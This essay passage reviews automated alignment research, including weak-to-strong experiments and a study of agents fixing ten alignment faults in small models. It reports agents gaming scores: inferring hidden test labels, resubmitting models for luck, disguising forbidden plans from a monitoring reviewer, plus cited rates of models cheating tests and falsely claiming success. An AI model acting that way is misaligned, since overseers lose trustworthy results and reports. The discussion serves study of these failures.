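(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46, or about 61%.

The student therefore trains on a label that leans towards A, contrary to its teacher's answer. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would fall to about 21% and the label would favour B. The method isn't given the teacher's true error rate, so it has to infer it from patterns of agreement, without seeing any correct answers.

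Most of the other methods that Wen and colleagues describe also use the student's existing knowledge to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, which scored 0.75, gives priority to examples that have the same label as their neighbours in the student's representations. The researchers found a few of the agents' ideas strange but could follow all of them. Checking a method took them far less time than inventing one would have.

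### Transfer to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on different tasks: judging whether answers to mathematics problems and solutions to programming problems were correct. They allowed changes to a method's settings but not to its components. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the best existing method's score there. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

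The last test was on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain was 0.5 points, small enough to be noise.

The two accounts disagree about which method this was. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated this. But Wen and colleagues identify it as the unreliable-witness method, which had scored 0.78. Their version is probably correct, because they name the method and point to its description. The method that scored 0.97 isn't among the five they describe in detail, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93. Neither account reports testing it on a production model.

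The unreliable-witness method can correct a teacher only if the untrained student has a useful preference. If the student in the example had given A a 50% chance, the combined label would have followed the teacher, at 40% for A and 60% for B. Wen and colleagues report that this is roughly what went wrong, since the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a single letter, A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have produced stronger preferences. They haven't reported trying this.

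The 0.5 points are also in different units, since they are a change on Anthropic's evaluation. Converting them to a PGR requires the gap between teacher and ceiling, which neither account gives. If that gap was very small, even a good method would have gained little.

### Shortcuts to a high score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without learning from the weak teacher. On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher and pick that answer. On the programming task, the solutions came from several language models, and an agent worked out how to group them by model and which models were more often right. Agents also wrote tests for the programming solutions and ran them, which gave the labels directly.

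Other shortcuts exploited the scoring. Training involves chance, so the same method gives a slightly different result each time. An agent could train many copies, submit them all and use the highest-scoring one to train the next generation. Agents also inferred a few hidden test labels by changing individual predictions and watching whether the score rose.

Wen and colleagues write that none of them had predicted any of these shortcuts, although they had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on. When they closed one route, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used the same tricks and chose their submissions more carefully.

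Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and its examples come from the math and programming tasks. The 0.97 came from the chat task, which the researchers had chosen because it was harder to cheat on. But the agents had unlimited submissions on that task too, and they used the test set to choose between methods. As the researchers put it, "essentially our test set is a validation set". The 0.97 therefore isn't a held-out result, because a held-out test is one that a method's developers never optimize against.

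Selection alone can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.80, and chance shifts each measurement with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of a hundred runs will then score about 0.93 on average. Neither account includes an estimate of how much of the 0.97 comes from selection. Burns and colleagues were more careful in 2023, when they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods.

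Tests on unfamiliar data don't catch every shortcut. Wen and colleagues found that methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also did well on the harder problems set aside to test generalization. The most common answer to a mathematics problem is often right in other datasets too. A shortcut can therefore work reliably without showing how a person could supervise a more capable system. Running the code is a sensible way to check a short program, but the original concern is about work that has no such check.

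To reduce the problem, Wen and colleagues suggest having agents work with several datasets during the search, then having people test the methods on entirely new datasets. Anthropic had agents work with several datasets in a separate study in August 2026.

### A limited trial or a misleading score

Anthropic presents the Sonnet 4 result as an early trial of one idea, using a simple measure of the model's preferences. The Decoder's article is more sceptical and emphasizes that the gains disappeared outside the laboratory. Both report that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

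The production trial doesn't show which of these readings is right, because it didn't test the best method, and most of the information needed by the method it did test was missing. The main experiment provides stronger evidence that the score failed to measure what it was meant to. Agents could raise PGR without using the teacher, and the best method lost about half its score between chat and code. But a method that only fitted the chat data wouldn't have reached 0.94 on mathematics. The agents found at least one technique that works beyond the task they developed it on, though how far beyond is unclear.

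In 2023 the confidence method failed on ChatGPT preference data, and in 2026 the agents' method made no measurable difference on Anthropic's. The two results aren't directly comparable, and better methods may yet succeed. But the weakest results are on the most relevant data, because these companies would use weak-to-strong training to align a chatbot by predicting which answers people prefer.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), discusses what such experiments leave for people to do. It cites the April experiment as an example of agents optimizing a measure of alignment. The paper distinguishes *crisp tasks*, which have clear criteria of success, from *fuzzy tasks*, where experts may reasonably disagree about whether the work is good. Raising PGR is a crisp task, but people still have to do the fuzzy task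 of deciding whether a higher PGR means better supervision. Inventing PGR was also a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take on that kind of work only at a later stage of automation.

Anthropic largely agrees that most alignment problems are less tidy, and says it chose this one because it has a single objective measure. It adds that if agents discovered a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, researchers could use it to train agents on fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project, where human judgement is the weak teacher. Bowkis and colleagues also list generalization from easier tasks as one of two possible ways forward, but point out that somebody would have to predict how well the training had generalized, since nobody can measure it directly on tasks that people judge badly. PGR can't be used for that prediction, because calculating it requires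 correct answers, which are missing for these tasks.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on the student's errors and attributes them mainly to the teacher and the training objective. The results suggest that the teacher has to do well on new examples and that its confidence has to match how often it is right. The student also must not train on the teacher's labels for too long, or it learns the teacher's mistakes. When people judge work they can't follow, their confidence may not match their accuracy.

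Progress on the formal problem seems solid. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the 2023 experiment with open models and found a positive PGR on nearly all datasets. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the small model criticizes the large model's work instead of providing labels, and training on these criticisms made the large model better at following instructions and scientific reasoning. Writing criticisms is closer to what a human reviewer does, although the reviewer is still a small language model. No outside group seems to have published a replication of the April experiment, even though Anthropic has released its code and data.

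Weak-to-strong supervision may not be necessary for supervising more capable systems, because people might instead use AI assistance to check work they couldn't check alone. Burns and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. The problem is still relevant, since a weak-to-strong method that worked on superhuman systems would help a great deal. It is also closer to its motivating concern than the norm-bounded image problem was, because its inventors stated the main differences between the problem and the concern at the start and asked others to reduce them.

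The April experiment produced methods much faster, but those differences remained, because the teacher was still a small model and the student had still learned from human text. Burns and colleagues had suggested checking whether the differences matter by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results resembled those with small models as supervisors. Such a test would be too slow for an agent to run hundreds of times in a week, but it would measure how a strong model responds to people's mistakes, which PGR with a small model as teacher doesn't.

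## Ten alignment failures as benchmark tasks for AI agents

In the April experiment, agents raised PGR partly through tricks unrelated to weak supervision. Two of the experiment's researchers then helped design a task with more safeguards. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported how well agents could correct ten specific faults in small language models.

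These faults already had public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a fixed scoring method, so an agent can find out within an hour or so whether a change raised the score. But the change may raise the score without correcting the fault.

### How the study guarded against shortcuts

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper explaining its method and why it should work, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. Another copy of Claude checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules. The agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring.

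Agents had to submit the trained model instead of its predictions, which made it harder to infer hidden labels, as some agents had done in April. A separate program ran the tests and returned only summary scores. The rules also forbade training on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues used four kinds of test:

- **Scored benchmarks.** Agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault.
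- **A capability check.** A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following precise instructions.
- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents never saw this one, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.
- **An audit.** In a tool called Petri, one language model invents situations meant to provoke the fault, over one, three or five turns of conversation. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The researchers didn't use the audit to choose between methods in the main study.

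For each scored benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

*c* = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If training raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7, *c* is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for two benchmarks is √(*c*₁ × *c*₂). The table compares this with an ordinary average.

| | Gap closed on benchmark 1 | Gap closed on benchmark 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
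|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Method B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Method C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Method B has the best ordinary average, but method C has the best geometric mean. An agent trying to improve method B should also work on benchmark 2, which it has neglected. Ten more points there would raise the geometric mean from 30% to 42%, while ten more on benchmark 1 would raise it only to 32%.

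### Results on the ten faults

The agents improved the overall score for every fault, though by very different amounts.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it reads | 79% |
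| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
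| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure is the best of many attempts, so luck probably inflates it somewhat. The hidden benchmark is a better test because luck on the scored benchmarks should not carry over to it. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

For each fault, Chen and colleagues ran the remaining tests on whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when they applied these methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, though the largest had 14 billion parameters, which is still small. In the audit, the chosen methods made the original models safer for almost every fault and conversation length.

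Two high benchmark scores also carried over unequally to the audit. In three-turn conversations about prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the safest possible rating. On deception it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although that method had closed 82% of the benchmark gap. The benchmark and audit scales aren't equivalent, and the audit is strict because it counts the worst moment in a conversation. Even so, someone who saw only the benchmark scores would have expected similar success on both faults.

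A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard was rated 5.4 in the audit, which is within the margin of error of the winner's 5.7. This could mean that further gains on the benchmarks had stopped making the model more honest, as Goodhart's law would suggest. But the researchers audited only four methods for each of two faults, and they point out that slow, steady improvement could look the same.

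The capability tests were so small that a method could lose roughly 11 points on one of them and still pass the check. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

### Comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to write a training method for one of seven faults. The researchers implemented the ideas and scored them with the same benchmarks. The agents found a better method for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

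The people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and made about 150 attempts per fault. The researchers therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They see them as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

The deception results suggest that the agents' main advantage was being able to try again. The best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so the model had to learn to correct only the false ones instead of contradicting everything.

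According to Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 20% figure appears to be an average over all the human ideas, since the best one that passed the capability check closed at least half the gap. For the other faults, no human idea closed more than 23% of the gap.

Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't, perhaps because every run began with a review of published methods. In April, by contrast, agents had needed different starting directions to avoid settling on similar ideas. The August agents also settled on similar ideas. When the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas about jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

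### When agents optimized a single benchmark

To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, the researchers had some agents optimize only one. For jailbreaks, they set up three teams of eight agents and scored each team on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on its team's benchmark for HarmBench, 24% for JailbreakBench and 79% for StrongREJECT.

They then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team hadn't optimized for. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams. Each team's results improved on one benchmark and got worse on two. The agents had made steady, measurable progress, but none of the winning methods made the model more resistant to jailbreaks in general.

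Many methods that would otherwise have scored well failed a separate check for excessive refusals. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap and the accepted ones 29%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, but it would get an excellent score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests.

An earlier trial on prompt injection gave less clear results. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it had optimized. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues concluded that the method had learned the surface features of one benchmark. But their chart shows that it closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, which tests agents that use tools, so it did generalize to one of the three new tests.

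The jailbreak trial is stronger evidence because all three teams failed in the same way. Together, the trials suggest that optimizing for a single benchmark sometimes produces a general improvement, but that nobody can tell from the score whether it has. The researchers recommend that agents optimize for as many benchmarks as possible. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one test, but it doesn't help if all the tests leave out the same thing.

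### Cheating

A monitoring system built from Claude models read the full records of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same model again hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

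Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method. But the count includes only cheating that the monitor could detect. The researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent more determined to get a high score might tamper with the scoring or cherry-pick its results.

### Whether the benchmarks capture the concern

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They contrast it with tasks that people can't judge reliably. Bowkis and colleagues argue that serious errors in such tasks might go unnoticed. But people chose the benchmarks and had to judge whether each one measured the fault they were worried about.

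The deception benchmarks test whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. For example, a small model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then go along with a passage that says it is Sydney. This fault is worth correcting, but the concern about a more capable model is that it might mislead its supervisors to serve some goal, perhaps only when it expects not to be caught. Training a model to correct false statements about capital cities may have no effect on that.

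The hidden benchmarks can't settle this, because the researchers chose them to test the same kind of behaviour in a new setting. They regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, as different problems that may need different solutions. The audit also tests for the behaviour that the benchmarks measure. The hidden benchmarks and the audit are good tests of whether a method has merely fitted the scored benchmarks, but neither tests for a kind of deception that all of the benchmarks omit.

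Sycophancy has the same difficulty. The benchmarks include cases where a user states a mistaken belief and the model agrees with it. A more capable model might please people in subtler ways, such as choosing which true facts to mention. A method that stops a small model from agreeing with mistaken beliefs might not prevent this.

The researchers did try one much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, create training data to correct all ten faults at once. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

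That result is less convincing than it looks, because the agent was optimizing its score on the Petri audit, which the main study had used as an independent test. The researchers did reject methods that made the model more likely to recognize a test, since it might then behave well only during tests. They also caution that the result covers only these ten faults, not alignment as a whole.

The researchers didn't check in any of the experiments whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Agents also have no score to improve for a failure that doesn't have a benchmark yet.

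Chen and colleagues later narrowed the paper's title from "Alignment Failures" to "Well-characterized Alignment Failures", which fits the evidence better. Agents found methods that also worked on tests they hadn't seen, but the evidence covers faults that people can already describe and measure. Correcting such faults is probably necessary for a trustworthy model, since one that gives in to simple pressure can't be relied on for much. But a more capable model could pass all of these tests and still deceive people in ways that nobody has yet learned to measure.

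## How to write a safety problem as a task for an AI agent

The most direct test of whether a powerful AI system is safe would be to put it somewhere it could do serious harm and watch what it does, but nobody can responsibly run that test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off in which the more directly feedback measures what people care about, the less safe it is to collect.

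Bowkis and colleagues start from the premise that researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they study proxies such as honesty tests, signals inside the network and experiments on weaker models. A program can score a proxy, but somebody still has to judge what the score implies about the system they are worried about. That is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues think people do it badly.

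Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though nobody could write down the exact rule. Others are *hard to supervise*, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a similar mistake, because a company that trusts an overly optimistic safety assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

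Even tasks that look precise require judgement. An agent searching for ways to make a model misbehave has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations and how to interpret the transcripts. Each decision affects what the final number means.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues leave aside agents that deliberately sabotage research. Even without sabotage, they expect people to miss more of an agent's mistakes than of a colleague's, for several reasons:

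- Developers train agents partly on human approval. This removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
- Copies of one model share the same weights and training data, and may all make the same mistake.
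- Agents produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.
- Solutions for systems more capable than people may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports as evidence that current models already make errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents overstate their success, but somebody caught these errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today. They predict that errors will become harder to catch, and the last item on the list depends on systems that don't exist yet.

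Shared mistakes matter most when somebody combines many results into one assessment. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1:4 to 1:4,096, a probability of about 0.02%. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful theory of how models behave, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at about 11%. Treating the papers as independent can therefore make the assessment badly wrong even if none of them contains an error.

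Bowkis and colleagues also warn about agents that write their own metrics. People invented PGR, and agents optimized it. If agents invent the measures too, a flaw in one will affect every study that optimizes it, and people are more likely to miss the flaw. Gilmer and colleagues could criticize the rules of the image problem because they fit in a few lines that anyone could compare with what spammers do. A measure written by an agent might be a long program that calls several other models, which would be much harder to compare with the real threat.

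### The case for handing over scored problems

Wen and colleagues mainly argue that if agents can solve well-specified problems, researchers will have more time for the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. They expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, since somebody has to find measures that agents can optimize without overfitting.

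In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put an agent's model fees at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers.

The two sides agree about much of this. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, say that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues describe optimizing a given measure as an early stage of automation, during which people still make most of the important judgements. The plan therefore depends on people using the time they save to examine the measures, which is the work Wen and colleagues call the bottleneck, rather than to read more of the agents' output.

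Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they check whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or proofs, so they have to judge by thinking about it. People have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual questions. Carlsmith is therefore optimistic about automating work that experiments or formal methods can check, and wants to use a great deal of it to develop ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it at difficulty 2, which would give them evidence about how it will do at difficulty 3, where they can't check its answers.

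Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be very weak evidence. People reviewing an agent's research likewise need to know how the agent arrived at it. Wen and colleagues point out that agents have an advantage here because their logs record every failed attempt, while human researchers usually publish only what worked.

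In Carlsmith's categories, raising a score is "number-go-up" work, but deciding whether the score represents the concern is largely conceptual. This limits the plan, because in most of the earlier cases the mathematics was sound and the trouble was in the choice of definition. Agents that only raise scores would speed up the mathematics without helping to choose better definitions.

Jan Leike, who worked on both weak-to-strong studies, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent much of 2025 working on hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress. He considers automated alignment research such a task, but doubts that this necessarily prevents it.

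### Many requirements, each with a limit

*Alignment via Generalization* proposes a way to make the measure itself less fragile. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would replace the single score with a large collection of proxies. Each proxy has a loss function ℓ that measures how badly the system does, a set of situations *D* to measure it in, and a limit τ on the acceptable average loss. The aim is to find a system *h* that minimizes

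Pr[ average of ℓ(*h*, *x*) over *D* > τ ],

where the probability is over proxies drawn at random from the collection. In other words, the system should fail as few requirements as possible.

A system gets no credit for doing better than a limit requires, so it can't make up for missing one limit by doing well on another. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used discourages such trade-offs but still allows them. For example, a method that closes 96% of the gap on one benchmark and 30% on another has a geometric mean of 54%, which beats a method that closes 50% on both. If each benchmark had a minimum of 40%, the first method would fail and the second would pass.

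Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove how much testing is enough. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and to be accepted, a system must pass 120 newly drawn requirements, each tested on 35 fresh cases. If the system's true loss is more than 0.1 over the limit on more than 5% of all requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120.

This guarantee applies to a system that was finished before the test. An agent that fails, revises its method and tries again needs new requirements each time. At about 150 attempts per fault, as in the August study, certifying every attempt would take 18,000 requirements. Certifying only the final method would be more practical.

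The guarantee also covers only the collection of requirements that somebody chose. If every requirement leaves out the same kind of deception, the guarantee has the same weakness as the August benchmarks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but they don't say how to keep it from sharing the blind spots of the system under test. Their proposal, which is entirely theoretical so far, shows how to test whether a system meets requirements it hasn't seen, but people still have to decide which requirements to include.

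### What speed changes

Human researchers often took about five years to notice that a precise problem had missed the concern behind it. Szegedy and colleagues posed the adversarial image problem in 2013, and Gilmer and colleagues published their critique in 2018. Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and the proof that an indifferent agent neglects its shutdown button came in 2015. The exact definition of unlearning dates from 2019, and the paper on ununlearning dates from 2024. Watermarks were an exception, since the impossibility proof appeared in the same year as the green-list scheme.

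The delay wasn't always due to a lack of good tests. Schwinn and colleagues note that later evaluations often broke image defences with standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published.

Agents came close to the maximum PGR in five days, and in the August study they had at most 48 hours for each fault. This speed makes some misses much cheaper to find. A research group can give agents a draft task over a weekend and see how they raise the score. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 in model fees, plus the cost of training the models. In April, such a search revealed shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. In August, agents that optimized a single jailbreak benchmark soon showed that a gain on it needn't carry over to others.

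Speed can also make it harder to notice that a problem misses the concern behind it. During those five years, people outside the field had time to compare the problem with their own experience. A two-day search ends before outsiders hear of it, and it leaves a lot to read. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote 1,601 short papers about their methods. At half an hour each, one person would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read them.

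Some misses also depend on facts that no search can produce. Apruzzese and colleagues learned from a security company's records that phishers crop logos to evade detection. Optimizing robust accuracy faster would never have revealed this.

Agents make it easier to discover that a task missed the concern behind it when a second measurement can reveal the miss and somebody has planned that measurement in advance. When the miss shows only in real use, agents make it easier to overlook, because they get a high score long before anyone sees the evidence against it. This problem may get worse as models improve. Chen and colleagues warn that tests of alignment could become slower while capabilities work continues to get quick feedback.

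### An illustration: watermark robustness as an agent task

The two specifications below and their numbers are invented. The first gives an agent the usual formal problem. The second is meant to keep the agent's work connected to the concern behind that problem.

| Part of the task | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not stated | Help a teacher recognize an essay that a student generated with this company's model and then disguised |
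| Final score | Share of 200-token marked texts still detected after 50 scattered random replacements | Cost in money and hours of the cheapest attack that hides the mark without lowering the essay's grade |
| Limits | None | At most 1 honest essay in 10,000 flagged; at most 5% of forgeries accepted; no loss of quality that readers notice |
| Results that don't count | None | Gains against random edits alone; gains that come from making essays longer; detectors that recognize the test texts |
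| Attacker | Random edits, fixed in advance | A separate team that studies the finished design without the key, then has a week and $1,000 to train a rewriter |
| Hidden test | None | Topics, languages and rewriting programs that the agent never sees, used once |
| When to reopen the definition | Never | The team's attack costs less than a tenth of what the agent's own tests suggested, or students evade detection in a way the task doesn't cover |

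An agent could do well on the first version by choosing a worse watermark. In the earlier example, 100 of 200 tokens are green and chance would give 50. If the green list depends on the previous token, each replacement disturbs two tokens. After 50 replacements, about 75 green tokens remain and *z* is about 4.1, barely above the threshold of 4. If the same list applies throughout the text, each replacement disturbs only one token, so about 87 remain and *z* is about 6.1. The agent would therefore choose the fixed list, even though forgers copied that design most successfully in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* and RLCracker's small rewriter almost always removed it.

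That design would fail the revised version because its forgeries would exceed the 5% limit. The final score measures the effort needed to remove the watermark, because Zhang and colleagues' proof suggests that a determined attacker can eventually remove any watermark. An agent told to make removal impossible could therefore succeed only by finding a gap in the test, but it might be able to make removal take more effort.

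The revised version also takes more time and money to test. Teachers have to grade essays without knowing which ones were rewritten. Checking the false-alarm limit takes about 30,000 honest essays, because it takes that many without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The agent can't repeat all this hundreds of times, so it would still need a quick score during its search, such as the detection rate after several known programs have paraphrased the essays. The full tests would then show whether the quick score was misleading.

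Stating the purpose also reveals a problem that no watermark can solve. A student can use another company's model that doesn't mark its text, or an open model with the watermark switched off. A teacher who reads the purpose might decide to have students write in class instead, an option the first version gives no reason to consider.

### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Chen and colleagues tried many of these safeguards together in August, and the combination seems to work for faults that already have good benchmarks. But the study can't show how much most of the safeguards contributed, because they were always in place. The main exception is the use of more than one benchmark, since the team also ran agents on just one.

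The agents in that study also had a list of forbidden shortcuts. Such a list is useful but probably never complete, because the April agents kept finding new shortcuts.

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks are strong evidence for letting the attacker move last, but people rather than AI agents had designed the defences those attacks broke. Neither Anthropic experiment gave a separate team time to study the winning method and train an attack against it. Doing so would be a natural next test for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

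Limits have been tried only in part, in the August study's capability check. Nobody seems to have tried Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's larger scheme on an agent's research.

Stating the purpose and setting a condition for reopening the definition are both untested. Researchers could test the first by having two groups of agents optimize the same score, telling only one group what the score is for, and comparing their results on a hidden test. The second depends on people noticing that something is wrong. To measure how well people do this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to find them.

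They also suggest testing agents on research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends. Critiques of the older cases are probably in that data, so those cases would be poor tests of whether an agent can notice a miss by itself.
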